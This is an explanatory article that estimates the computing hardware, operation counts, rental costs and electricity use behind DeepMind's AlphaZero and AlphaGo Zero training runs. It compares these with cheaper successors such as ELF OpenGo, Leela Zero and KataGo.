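# The computing hardware behind AlphaZero and AlphaGo Zero

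## What hardware did AlphaZero use, and what did each part do?

AlphaZero is a program that plays chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. DeepMind, a London AI company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, introduced it in December 2017. The program starts with only the rules of a game and learns by playing against itself (self-play). It grew out of AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without any records of human games. Within a day and a half of training for each game, AlphaZero could beat the champion chess program Stockfish, the champion shogi program Elmo, and an earlier version of AlphaGo Zero at Go.

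Training was this quick because DeepMind used thousands of chips. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, a 2017 preprint by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reports that 5,000 first-generation tensor processing units (TPUs) played the games and 64 second-generation TPUs trained the neural network on the results. TPUs are chips that Google designed for neural-network arithmetic. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, the same team's fuller account, published in *Science* a year later, also gives 5,000 chips for self-play, but some of its other figures differ from the preprint's.

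### The self-play loop

AlphaZero is built around a neural network that takes a board position as input and outputs a probability for each move, plus one number that estimates the result of the game. Running the network without changing it is called inference.

AlphaZero chooses each move by running a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations in a series of simulations, rather than simply playing the move that the network rates highest. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows a line of moves, favouring moves that the search has rarely tried, that the network rates as probable and that have turned out well so far. When the line reaches a position that is new to the search, the network evaluates it, and the search includes that value in the averages for the moves that led there. In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for every move, so each move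 normally required about 800 network evaluations. It then chose a move at random, in proportion to how often the search had visited each one.

A finished game has a result *z*: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. Each position goes to the training chips together with this result and the search's visit proportions, **π**. One training step takes a batch of 4,096 positions and adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

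*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

where *v* is the network's estimate of the result and **p** its move probabilities. The first term penalises bad predictions of the result. The second penalises move probabilities that differ from what the search preferred, and the third keeps the parameters small. The search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, so a network that imitates the search improves, and the next searches improve with it.

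The updated parameters then go back to the chips that play the games. In AlphaGo Zero, a new network had to win 55% of its games against the best previous one before it could take over self-play. AlphaZero has no such test and always uses the latest parameters for self-play. Matthew Lai, one of AlphaZero's authors, posted part of the official pseudo-code in *Alphazero news* (2018), a thread on the computer-chess forum TalkChess. The pseudo-code specifies 5,000 "actors" playing games and a new checkpoint of the network every 1,000 steps, or about every 46 seconds at the pace of the chess run.

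Self-play needed thousands of chips and training only a few dozen, mostly because each move required 800 evaluations. A self-play search in chess took 40 milliseconds, or 20,000 evaluations per second. Each search seems to have run on one chip, because Silver and colleagues measured 80,000 positions per second in chess on a machine with four TPUs, 40,000 in shogi and 16,000 in Go, and each of these is exactly four times the self-play rate. If 5,000 chips kept up the chess rate for the nine hours of the run, they made about 3.2 trillion evaluations. Over the same nine hours, the training chips processed 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, or 2.9 billion positions. That is roughly 1,100 evaluations for every position used in training (about 750 in shogi and 850 in Go). A training position takes about three times as much computation as an evaluation, because the calculation must also run backwards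 through the network to find how each parameter should change, but self-play still required hundreds of times as much computation as training.

Self-play is also easy to divide among many chips because the games do not depend on one another. Each chip needs only the latest parameters and sends back only a short record of the game. The training chips all work on the same network and have to combine their changes at every step, more than 20 times a second in the chess run, so a small group of closely connected chips works better for training than thousands of scattered ones.

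### Two generations of TPU

Google put the first-generation TPU into its data centres in 2015. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes a chip for inference only. Its core is a grid of 256 × 256 units. Each unit multiplies two 8-bit integers and adds the product to a running sum, 700 million times a second. The chip's peak is therefore 92 trillion operations per second, counting multiplications and additions separately. It has a power rating of 75 watts and drew about 40 when busy. The chip sits on a card that plugs into an ordinary server, and the servers that Jouppi and colleagues measured each held four.

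Eight-bit integers can take only 256 values. That is usually precise enough for running a trained network, and it saves a lot of energy and chip area. But training makes a very large number of very small adjustments, most of which would be lost in rounding. Jouppi and colleagues note that virtually all training at the time used floating-point numbers, which can represent very small and very large values. Google bought ordinary graphics processors (GPUs) for training.

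The chip was tested on six applications, including two convolutional networks, which pass the same small filters over every part of the input. One was an AlphaGo network and the other was Inception, an image-recognition network. The results list them only as CNN0 and CNN1, so it is unclear which of the two speeds was AlphaGo's. CNN0 ran at 86 trillion operations per second, 93% of the chip's peak, and CNN1 ran at 14.1 trillion.

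CNN0 is almost certainly AlphaGo. It processed eight inputs at a time and performed 2,888 operations for each byte of weights. A convolutional network uses each weight once at every point on the board, and a Go board has 19 × 19 = 361 points, so processing eight boards uses each weight 8 × 361 = 2,888 times.

A first-generation TPU could therefore run a Go network at close to full speed, but it is less clear whether it did so for AlphaZero. The test network, CNN0, was earlier and smaller, with 16 layers, and the figure of 86 trillion operations per second leaves out the host server's work. Communication with the server alone took time equal to 51% of the chip's running time on CNN0. The chip's internal counters also showed the multipliers doing useful work about 78% of the time, which suggests a figure below 86 trillion.

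The second generation, which Google announced in 2017, made training possible by adding floating-point arithmetic and a fast direct link between chips. The arithmetic included bfloat16, a 16-bit format that covers the same range of sizes as the usual 32-bit numbers but with less precision. In lecture slides on the history of the design, Jouppi puts the link at 50 times the speed of Ethernet and a tenth of the cost. Google mounted four of these chips on each board, and people have used "TPU" both for one chip and for the whole board.

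### The reported runs

DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. The preprint has these figures:

| Game | Training steps (4,096 positions each) | Training time | Self-play games | Time per search (800 simulations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 700,000 | 9 hours | 44 million | 40 ms |
| Shogi | 700,000 | 12 hours | 24 million | 80 ms |
| Go | 700,000 | 34 hours | 21 million | 200 ms |

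AlphaZero overtook its rival programs before its training run ended. In games at one second per move, it passed Stockfish after 4 hours of training, Elmo in under 2 hours, and AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol, after 8 hours.

The numbers in the table are reasonably consistent. If each of the 5,000 chips played one game at a time without a break, the times and game counts imply that games averaged about 92 moves in chess (counting each player's move separately), 113 in shogi and 146 in Go. These lengths are believable, though the Go figure is a little short unless the losing side often resigned early.

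### Where the two papers disagree

The first disagreement is over the number of TPUs used for training. The preprint lists 64 second-generation TPUs, and the *Science* paper lists 16. DeepMind may have counted chips in the preprint and four-chip boards in the *Science* paper, since 16 × 4 = 64. The rest of the record fits this explanation. Yamashita (2019), in *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, a message to the Computer-go mailing list, compared the tables of training statistics in the two versions and found those for chess and shogi unchanged. It would be odd for DeepMind to have removed three quarters of the training hardware and still finished in the same nine hours for chess and twelve for shogi.

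A rough calculation supports the same conclusion. The network has about 40 convolutional layers, each applying 256 filters at all 64 squares of a chessboard, and each filter covers 3 × 3 squares and 256 channels. Evaluating a position takes about 3 billion operations, and training on one takes about 9 billion. To complete 700,000 steps in nine hours, the training hardware had to sustain about 800 trillion operations per second. A second-generation chip peaks at about 45 trillion, so 16 single chips could reach at most 720 trillion. Sixteen boards could sustain the required rate at about 28% of their peak.

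So the 16 "TPUs" in *Science* were probably boards. But neither paper defines the unit or explains the change, and the claim that the two numbers describe the same hardware is a conjecture unless an author confirms it.

The second disagreement is over Go, and a difference in units cannot explain it. The training time is 34 hours in the preprint and 13 days in *Science*. According to Yamashita, the number of self-play games also rises from 21 million to 140 million in the later version's table. Yamashita asked the list whether this was a typo.

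It looks much more like a second run:

| Go run | Preprint (2017) | *Science* (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 34 hours | 13 days |
| Self-play games | 21 million | 140 million |
| Passed AlphaGo Lee after | 8 hours, 165,000 steps | 30 hours, 74,000 steps |
| Average steps per second | 5.7 | 0.6 |
| Initial learning rate | 0.2 | 0.02 |

The figures within each column are consistent. At the rate of 165,000 steps in 8 hours, 700,000 steps take 34 hours. At 74,000 steps in 30 hours, they take just under 12 days, which is close to 13. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, also changed. The preprint uses the same starting value for all three games, while the pseudo-code that Lai posted uses a lower one for Go. DeepMind (2018) repeated the 13 days and the 30 hours in its announcement of the *Science* paper.

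The later run therefore had as many training steps as the first but took nine times as long. The self-play chips kept producing games throughout, generating about ten positions for each one used in training, compared with about one in the preprint's run. Training hardware that could manage 5.7 steps per second in 2017 would not have needed 13 days, so DeepMind presumably slowed it down on purpose. Neither paper gives a reason, but the slower pace may have been meant to give the network a fresher and more varied supply of games.

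The benefit of the extra games is unclear. AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero in the preprint and 61% in *Science*, although the second match allowed much more thinking time. But the choice of run greatly affects estimates of the computing behind AlphaZero, because self-play for Go took 170,000 chip-hours in the first run and 1.56 million in the second.

### The match machine

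AlphaZero used the 5,000 self-play chips and the second-generation TPUs only for training. It played its matches on a single machine, which Silver and colleagues describe in *Science* as having four first-generation TPUs and 44 CPU cores. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo Master also used one machine with four TPUs when it played 60 online games against top professionals around New Year 2017.

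AlphaZero trained on a supercomputer but played on a much smaller machine, and people have often confused the two. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura gave little weight to the 2017 chess result because he believed AlphaZero was using a Google supercomputer while Stockfish had something like his laptop. In the match, AlphaZero ran on four first-generation TPUs. DeepMind rates each one as roughly equal in inference speed to a Titan V, an expensive Nvidia graphics card sold to the public, but warns that the two designs are not directly comparable. By that measure, AlphaZero played on something like a workstation with four top-end graphics cards.

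The complaint that AlphaZero had more powerful hardware still has some merit. Four first-generation TPUs have a combined peak of 368 trillion 8-bit operations per second, while Jouppi and colleagues put an 18-core Intel processor from 2015 at 2.6 trillion. Stockfish had 44 CPU cores in the *Science* match. DeepMind answered that each program ran on the hardware its developers had designed it for, and that Stockfish cannot use GPUs or TPUs.

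The match machine's reported speed in chess also fell, from 80,000 positions per second in the earlier paper to about 60,000 in the later one, but this need not reflect a change in hardware. A contributor to *Alphazero news* quoted the exact later figure, 63,000, and asked whether someone had overclocked the TPUs the year before. Lai replied that he believed the first figure came from the starting position alone, while the second was an average over all moves.

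### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind disclosed less about AlphaGo Zero's hardware. Its researchers reported in *Nature* in 2017 that they trained the network with 64 GPU workers and 19 CPU parameter servers, which hold the shared parameters and combine the workers' updates. AlphaGo Zero played on a single machine with four TPUs, as AlphaZero did later.

The *Nature* paper does not give the number of chips that generated the self-play games, an omission that is easy to miss. After reading the paper, GCP, a contributor to the Computer-go list, remarked that many things look fast "if you can throw 64 GPU workers at a problem". If AlphaGo Zero's workload resembled AlphaZero's, those 64 workers did only a small part of the computing. In the lecture slides *AlphaZero Results*, McAllester (2020) estimates about 1,000-fold parallelism in self-play, based on the 4.9 million games that AlphaGo Zero played in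 three days at 0.4 seconds per move.

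## How many operations did the training take?

DeepMind's papers do not give the total number of operations (single additions or multiplications) used to train AlphaZero or AlphaGo Zero, but they contain enough detail to estimate it. AlphaZero's self-play in chess took about 10²² operations, and the training steps took several hundred times fewer. AlphaGo Zero's longer run took about 3 × 10²³ operations.

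### Two ways to estimate

One method is to work out from a neural network's layout how many operations it needs to evaluate one position, then multiply this by the number of evaluations. The other is to multiply the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that a program achieves.

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), a study of the largest AI training runs, used both methods where it could. For AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, counting gave 0.0054 petaflop/s-days and the hardware method gave 0.0058. (A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations.) The methods agreed less well for Neural Architecture Search, a larger project, where counting gave 22 petaflop/s-days and the hardware method gave 31.

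The weak point of the hardware method is utilisation, which developers rarely report. OpenAI usually assumed 33% for GPUs. *Estimation*, a methods guide from the research group Epoch AI, gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs. Epoch AI prefers counting operations because it avoids having to guess utilisation.

Both organisations count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, and neither adjusts for numerical precision. This matters for AlphaZero because its self-play used 8-bit integer operations, which are much simpler than the 16-bit or 32-bit floating-point operations in most training totals.

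### Self-play in chess

At 40 milliseconds per search, the 5,000 self-play chips had time for 4.05 billion searches in the nine-hour chess run, or 3.24 trillion evaluations.

The number of operations in one evaluation depends on the network. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the 2017 *Nature* paper on AlphaGo Zero, describes two sizes. The smaller has one convolutional layer followed by 19 residual blocks, each containing two convolutional layers. The larger has 39 such blocks. DeepMind calls them the 20-block and 40-block networks. AlphaZero used the same settings as AlphaGo Zero unless its preprint states otherwise, but the preprint does not specify which network size AlphaZero used.

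Assume the smaller one. At every point on the board, a layer with 256 filters, each covering 3 × 3 points and 256 channels, performs

3 × 3 × 256 × 256 = 589,824 multiplications

and about as many additions. For 38 layers and 64 squares, this comes to 2.87 billion operations. The first layer and the output layers bring it close to 3 billion. Self-play in chess then took

3.24 × 10¹² evaluations × 3 × 10⁹ operations ≈ 9.7 × 10²¹ operations,

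or about 110 petaflop/s-days.

AlphaZero must have used a network close in size to the smaller one, because the larger one would have exceeded the chip's peak of 92 trillion operations per second. At 20,000 evaluations per second, the larger network would have required almost 120 trillion operations per second from each chip. The smaller one would have required about 60 trillion, or 65% of the peak.

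A utilisation of 65% is high, but these chips were designed for this work, and Google's tests had run a Go network even closer to the peak. The search also helped keep the chips in use. In AlphaGo Zero, it sent positions to the network in batches of eight. To fill a batch, the search has to choose several positions before the network has evaluated the first, and without some correction it would keep choosing the same one. It therefore temporarily treats each pending position as a loss, which pushes the next simulation towards a different line. As Brian Lee explains in *AlphaGo Zero* (2017), a post on the blog Modern Descartes, this also lets the CPU prepare the next batch while the TPU works on the current one.

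The hardware method gives a similar answer, with a wider range. Running at peak speed for the full nine hours, 5,000 chips could have performed 1.5 × 10²² operations, so the true figure must be lower. OpenAI's usual assumption of 33% utilization would give 5 × 10²¹, about half the figure from counting operations.

The count is more likely to be slightly too high than too low. The chips may have been idle at times, and a simulation that reaches the end of a game needs no evaluation because the rules determine the result. AlphaGo Zero also kept the relevant part of its search tree after each move. If AlphaZero did the same and counted the retained simulations among its 800, it needed fewer new evaluations. But this probably saved little, since a chip that evaluates 20,000 positions per second needs the full 40 milliseconds to evaluate 800.

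### Shogi, Go and the training steps

An evaluation takes more operations on a larger board, about 3.8 billion for the 81 squares of shogi and 16.2 billion for the 361 points of Go.

Counted separately, the training steps in the chess run took about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. Training on a chess position takes about 9 billion operations, three times as many as evaluating one, and the run trained on 2.87 billion positions.

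| AlphaZero run | Searches | Self-play operations | Training-step operations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 9 hours | 4.05 billion | 9.7 × 10²¹ | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 380 |
| Shogi, 12 hours | 2.70 billion | 8.2 × 10²¹ | 3.3 × 10¹⁹ | 250 |
| Go, 34 hours | 3.06 billion | 4.0 × 10²² | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 280 |
| Go, 13 days | 28.1 billion | 3.6 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 2,600 |

The ratios between self-play and training operations are more reliable than the totals. Both used the same network, so its size cancels out and the ratios depend only on how many positions each processed.

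The shogi run was the least efficient. An evaluation in shogi takes about a quarter more arithmetic than one in chess, yet a search took twice as long, and the chips reached only 41% of their peak. Something other than the network's arithmetic probably limited their speed. One possible cause is data transfer between the chip and its host server. Silver and colleagues encode a shogi position as 362 planes of numbers, compared with 119 in chess, and the network's output covers 11,259 possible moves instead of 4,672.

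In Go the chips ran at about 70% of their peak. The figures for the 13-day run assume that a search still took 0.2 seconds, as in the preprint. This seems reasonable, because it implies that the 140 million games averaged 200 moves each, a normal length for Go. The total depends far more on which Go run is counted than on any uncertainty about the network or the chips. The three games together took about 5.8 × 10²² operations with the preprint's Go run, and 3.8 × 10²³ with the 13-day one.

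### How many chips played AlphaGo Zero's games?

Silver and colleagues report two AlphaGo Zero runs in the *Nature* paper. The first used the 20-block network and produced 4.9 million games in three days. The second used the 40-block network and produced 29 million games in 40 days. Each search ran 1,600 simulations and took about 0.4 seconds. Outsiders have used the total thinking time in the first run to try to estimate the number of self-play chips, which was not disclosed.

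Brian Lee assumed 250 moves per game. Five million games at 0.4 seconds per move take 500 million seconds, or nearly 6,000 days. DeepMind would have needed about 2,000 TPUs to fit this into three days. Lee adds that Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo Zero's authors, confirmed the number.

Dan Huang (2018), in *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?*, made the same calculation with 211 moves per game and got 1,595 machines. He understood the paper to mean that each self-play machine had four TPUs, so he multiplied by four to get 6,380 chips.

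The two estimates are therefore closer than they look. Their game lengths differ slightly, and a factor of four comes from whether 0.4 seconds is the time for one TPU or for a machine with four. The *Nature* paper mentions a single four-TPU machine only when comparing AlphaGo Zero with other versions of AlphaGo, not when describing self-play.

AlphaZero's published speed suggests that AlphaGo Zero ran each search on one TPU chip rather than four. In Go, each AlphaZero chip evaluated 4,000 positions per second. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations in 0.4 seconds, which is also 4,000 per second. With the 20-block network, that rate takes about 70% of one chip's peak. If four chips had shared the work, each would have run at 18% of its peak, a quarter of the speed AlphaZero's chips reached a few months later with what seems to be the same size of network.

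This is an inference, because DeepMind could have made its software four times faster between the two projects, and Aja Huang's confirmation is second-hand. But the evidence suggests between 1,500 and 2,000 chips. McAllester's lower figure of about 1,000 comes from rounding the total thinking time to eight years, which implies games of only about 130 moves.

The second run may have used about as many chips as the first. If the 40-block network took twice as long per search and each game lasted 200 moves, playing 29 million games in 40 days would have required about 1,340 chips. The first run would have needed about 1,510 for games of the same length.

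### AlphaGo Zero's total

Counting operations avoids the dispute over chips, but it requires an average game length, which the *Nature* paper does not give. If games averaged 200 moves, the 40-day run made 5.8 billion searches and 9.3 trillion network evaluations. The 40-block network needs about 33 billion operations per evaluation, so self-play took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations. An average of 150 moves would lower this to 2.3 × 10²³, and 250 would raise it to 3.9 × 10²³.

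| AlphaGo Zero run | Training steps (2,048 positions each) | Self-play operations | Training-step operations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 blocks, 3 days | 700,000 | 2.5 × 10²² | 7.0 × 10¹⁹ | 360 |
| 40 blocks, 40 days | 3.1 million | 3.1 × 10²³ | 6.3 × 10²⁰ | 490 |

Two details in the *Nature* paper would slightly change the larger total. AlphaGo Zero played 400 games to test each new network, once every 1,000 steps. Over 3.1 million steps, these tests add 1.24 million games, or about 4%. The 40-day run also used a transposition table, which recognises positions that the search has already reached through a different order of moves. This would have lowered the total by saving some evaluations, but the paper does not give the number.

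OpenAI's estimate is about half as large. OpenAI plotted AlphaGo Zero as a point on a chart, and *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) gives the value as 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6 × 10²³ operations. OpenAI aimed to be correct within a factor of two to three, so the two figures are compatible. The reason for the gap is unclear because OpenAI's worked examples do not include AlphaGo Zero. Shorter games could explain part of it. OpenAI may also have combined the 29 million games with the smaller network, which would give 1.5 × 10²³ operations.

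The figure for the training steps fits the hardware DeepMind reported. If each of the 64 GPU workers had one GPU, each GPU had to average about 2.9 trillion operations per second to perform 6.3 × 10²⁰ in 40 days. OpenAI lists a peak of 8.5 trillion per second for the K80, a data-centre GPU of the period, and assumes that programs achieve a third of that, or 2.8 trillion. At that speed, self-play would have required more than 30,000 GPUs.

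Gian-Carlo Pascutto discovered this imbalance when he considered repeating the experiment. He had initially assumed that the 64 GPUs were the whole system, which suggested that one GPU could do the job in seven years. He then rebuilt the 40-block network and timed it on a GTX 1080 Ti, a high-end consumer graphics card, which took 9.3 seconds per self-play move. He calculated that at that speed the 29 million games would take about 1,700 years, and asked readers of the Computer-go list to tell him that he had "missed a factor of 100 or more somewhere" (Pascutto, 2017, *Zero performance*).

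The same card could train on 128 positions per second, so it would have finished all 3.1 million training steps in about a year and a half. The gap is even wider on this card than the operation counts suggest, because the card performed far more operations per second in training than when evaluating positions in batches of eight.

AlphaZero used several times as many chips as AlphaGo Zero, so running time is a poor guide to how many operations each took. AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run lasted 28 times as long as AlphaZero's 34-hour Go run but took only about eight times as many operations. AlphaZero's 13-day run took slightly more operations than AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run.

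## What did the training cost, and how much cheaper did it become?

DeepMind's papers on AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero do not give a training cost. The most commonly quoted figure for AlphaGo Zero, $35 million, is probably several times too high for repeating its 40-day run. Renting the hardware in 2018 would have cost something like $5–10 million, and Google's own cost was probably far lower. By 2019 the open-source program KataGo had reached a superhuman level at Go using GPUs that would have cost tens of thousands of dollars to rent.

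### Two figures of $35 million

Two unrelated estimates share this number. One is the price of equipment. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said the hardware used to train AlphaGo Zero had cost the company as much as $35 million, according to a news report that Carey quotes. The report adds that other DeepMind projects also used the hardware, so this is not the cost of a training run. If the equipment lasted three years and AlphaGo Zero had all of it for 40 days, the run used less than 4% of the equipment's life, or about $1.3 million of its price.

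The other figure is an estimate of the rental cost. In *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?*, Dan Huang assumed that the 29 million games of the 40-day run averaged 211 moves and that each move took 0.8 seconds, double the time in the three-day run, because the network had twice as many layers. This comes to 1.36 million hours of search. Huang multiplied this by four TPUs per search and by Google's rental price of $6.50 per TPU-hour, and got $35,354,222. The same method gives $2,986,822 for the three-day run.

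AlphaGo Zero probably used one TPU per search, rather than the four Huang assumed. Using one would reduce his cost estimates to about $8.8 million for the longer training run and $750,000 for the shorter one.

### What $6.50 an hour bought

The price is also a problem. Google began renting TPUs in February 2018, a month before Huang wrote. AI Impacts' *2018 price of performance by Tensor Processing Units* quotes the announcement, which offered a "Cloud TPU" with four chips and up to 180 teraflops (trillion floating-point operations per second) for $6.50 an hour. Feldman (2018), in *TPUs Go Public on Google Cloud*, also describes the rented unit as a board of four chips. The hardware was second-generation, because Google had given the same figure of 180 teraflops when it introduced that generation.

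Huang therefore priced each first-generation chip, which outsiders could not rent, as a whole board of four second-generation chips. A first-generation chip's peak speed is about half that of the whole board. Dividing the cost by four again would bring the 40-day run down to $2.2 million, but it would wrongly assume that the two kinds of chip are equally fast.

A better approach is to estimate how long the rented boards would have needed to do the same arithmetic. At 211 moves per game, the 40-day run took about 3.2 × 10²³ operations. The bill would have been about $4.5 million if the boards had reached 70% of their peak, as the first-generation chips seem to have done in Go, and about $9.7 million if they had reached a third. The lower utilisation is quite plausible, since AlphaZero's training hardware seems to have reached only about 28%. So $6.50 per first-generation chip is a reasonable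 price if the boards ran at a third of their peak, and too high if they ran closer to it.

In practice, nobody outside Google could have rented enough boards. The training would have taken around 1,000 of them for 40 days at about 50% utilisation, and Google was offering them only in limited quantities. The service also restricted the training of reinforcement-learning models such as AlphaGo Zero, according to AnandTech's *Google Announces Cloud TPU v2 Beta Availability for Google Cloud Platform* (2018). AI Impacts found that the boards offered less arithmetic per dollar than the cheapest GPUs.

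### What Google paid

Huang meant the estimate as a price for outsiders and noted that the rental rate probably included a healthy profit margin. Carey estimated the cost to Google itself from both $35 million figures. Starting from Hassabis's hardware figure, Carey allowed for the other projects and costs such as electricity, and arrived at $10–30 million. Starting from the rental figure, Carey assumed that cloud computing costs about ten times what Google pays internally, which gives around $3 million for the final run, or $3–10 million including the earlier experiments. Carey settled on roughly $10 million for the whole project.

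The tenfold discount is a guess, though not an absurd one. AI Impacts calculated that renting one board continuously for about three years would cost $171,000, so the discount implies that Google could buy a board and run it for that long for about $17,000. Carey's starting point, the $35 million rental figure, is a larger problem because it assumes four TPUs per search. Applying the same discount to $8.8 million instead puts the final run at about $0.9 million. This is close to the $1.3 million from spreading the hardware's price over three years, although both numbers depend on rough assumptions.

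Carey's first range is harder to defend because it counts between about a third and most of the equipment's price as a cost of AlphaGo Zero, even though DeepMind could keep using the equipment afterwards.

### AlphaZero's bill and its electricity

The same rate of $6.50 per chip-hour gives these figures for self-play, with one chip per search:

| Run | Self-play chip-hours | Cost at $6.50 per chip-hour | Electricity for the chips |
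|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 115,000 | $0.75 million | 4.6 MWh |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 1.36 million | $8.8 million | 54 MWh |
| AlphaZero chess, 9 hours | 45,000 | $0.3 million | 1.8 MWh |
| AlphaZero shogi, 12 hours | 60,000 | $0.4 million | 2.4 MWh |
| AlphaZero Go, 34 hours | 170,000 | $1.1 million | 6.8 MWh |
| AlphaZero Go, 13 days | 1.56 million | $10.1 million | 62 MWh |

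AlphaZero's training chips account for little of the total cost. The $6.50 rental rate applies only to these chips, because they were the only second-generation TPUs in the system. If DeepMind used 64 of them, or 16 boards, training the chess network cost about $940 at that rate, and even the 13-day Go run cost only about $32,000.

The figures in the electricity column are the chip-hours multiplied by the 40 watts that a busy first-generation chip drew. They leave out the host servers, the training hardware and the cooling, so the true figures must be higher, perhaps several times so. Electricity was still a minor expense, since 54 MWh costs $5,400 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

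Huang compared the power consumption of the three-day run with that of 12,760 human brains. This is exactly two brains for each of Huang's 6,380 TPUs, which is consistent with 40 watts per TPU and 20 watts per brain. If each search used one TPU, the number would fall to about 3,200 brains.

DeepMind (2017) published a chart showing AlphaGo's power consumption falling from over 40,000 watts for an early version to a small fraction of that for AlphaGo Zero. But the chart covers only the machines that played the matches, not the energy used in training.

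Each of these dollar figures covers one successful run and excludes salaries, failed runs and the experiments DeepMind needed to find settings that worked. AlphaZero's Go network alone seems to have had two full runs. Rental prices normally cover part of the cost of host machines and chip development, while estimates based on the chips' running costs include neither. Google designed the TPU for its data centres in general, so there is no obvious way to decide how much of the development cost belongs to a Go program. Even for final runs alone, Epoch AI warns in *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) that the true cost could be several times larger or smaller than its estimates.

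### ELF OpenGo and the Leela projects

DeepMind published its method but not its trained networks, so anyone who wanted a program like AlphaGo Zero had to pay to run the self-play again. Facebook did so for ELF OpenGo, its reimplementation of AlphaGo Zero, which trained for two weeks on 2,000 GPUs (28,000 GPU-days) and went on to beat professional players, according to *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020).

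The Leela projects divided among volunteers the work that Pascutto had calculated would take centuries on a single consumer card. Leela Zero for Go and a chess version built on the engine Sjeng began as programs without trained networks, and the volunteers donated GPU time to train the networks. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* counts both projects as successes. Sharing the work did not reduce the total computation, and its cost is hard to estimate because the time was donated on many different machines.

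Leela Zero is also not an independent repetition of the experiment, because at various points it trained on data from the stronger ELF networks, which are interchangeable with its own. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) notes that this probably made it learn faster than it would have alone.

### KataGo

That paper introduced KataGo, an open-source program by David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street. KataGo kept AlphaZero's basic loop of self-play, search and training but learned much more from each unit of computation. Its main training run took 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs and produced a network slightly stronger than ELF's final one.

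The saving came from several changes:

- **Search length.** AlphaZero searched every self-play move equally hard. KataGo searches most moves quickly and only some of them fully. A game yields only one result however long the program thinks, so quick searches provide more results for the same computation, while the full searches still provide good moves for the network to imitate.
- **Extra predictions.** KataGo's network also learns to predict which player will own each point of the board at the end. A win or a loss is a single piece of information about a game of 200 moves or more. Ownership shows the network where on the board the game was won.
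- **Global features.** KataGo adds layers that pool information from the whole board, not just from neighbouring points, so that a fight in one corner can affect the evaluation of another.
- **Growing networks.** The run started with a small network and moved to larger ones, which made the early games cheap. Jane Street's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, a blog post about the work, shows three sizes.

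The paper claims that KataGo learned about 50 times more efficiently than ELF. It measures this in network evaluations, not dollars or GPU time, and had to estimate ELF's total. It multiplied ELF's average game length by 1,600 simulations per move, then took off 20% for positions that ELF would have recognised from earlier in the search. A cruder comparison of GPU-days gives about the same ratio:

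| Training | GPU-days | Cost at $2.50 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| ELF OpenGo | 28,000 | $1.7 million |
| KataGo, 19-day run | under 570 | under $35,000 |
| KataGo, later networks | over 15,000 | over $0.9 million |

The assumed price is roughly what cloud companies charged in 2019 for a V100, Nvidia's data-centre GPU at the time. The last row comes from *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), which reports computation in V100 equivalents. KataGo made it cheap to reach a superhuman level, but its developers then used at least 26 times as much computation to make it stronger.

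The claim that KataGo matched ELF is well supported. The paper's main ratings come from games in which each program searched the same number of positions, which ignores differences in speed. The paper therefore also reports matches on a single V100, with ELF running on its own engine. KataGo won 246 of 400 games at nine seconds per move and 254 of 400 at 7.5 seconds, putting it 81 and 96 Elo points ahead, each with a margin of error of about 36.

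The saving may not carry over to other games. Predicting ownership helps in Go because the game is about territory, and chess has no equivalent. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a study of training on a small budget, treats KataGo as its closest precedent but warns that the best way to divide computation between finishing games and searching positions carefully may differ between Go and chess.

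It is also hard to say how much cheaper KataGo was than AlphaGo Zero, because the two have never played each other and their relative strength is uncertain. Wins against professionals don't establish it, since programs of very different strength can all beat them, and Elo ratings depend on the opponents in the pool. The robotics researcher Eric Jang, who rebuilt AlphaGo in 2026, was not certain whether KataGo is stronger than AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero or DeepMind's later program MuZero.

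In the same interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, Jang said that KataGo had cut the computation needed for a strong Go program 40-fold. He did not show the calculation, but Huang's 460,000 TPU-hours for the three-day run are about 34 times KataGo's 13,700 GPU-hours. If his figure comes from this comparison, it includes the same doubtful factor of four. With one TPU per search, the ratio is about eight for the three-day run and about 100 for the 40-day run. All these ratios compare hours on two different kinds of chip.

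### A rebuild for a few thousand dollars

Jang told the podcast that a few thousand dollars of rented computing could now do what had taken DeepMind a research team and millions of dollars. Jang's code repository for the resulting program, *AutoGo*, shows a cluster of four workstation GPUs, two RTX 6000 Ada cards and two from the newer RTX PRO 6000 line. One card trains the network and plays games, while the other three only play. The company Prime Intellect donated the GPU time.

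Some of the saving is in labour, because Jang asks Anthropic's model Claude to write the code, run the experiments and tune the settings, and then comments on the results. The network is conventional. Jang tried hard to make transformers, the design behind language models, outperform the older convolutional networks, but did not succeed at this budget.

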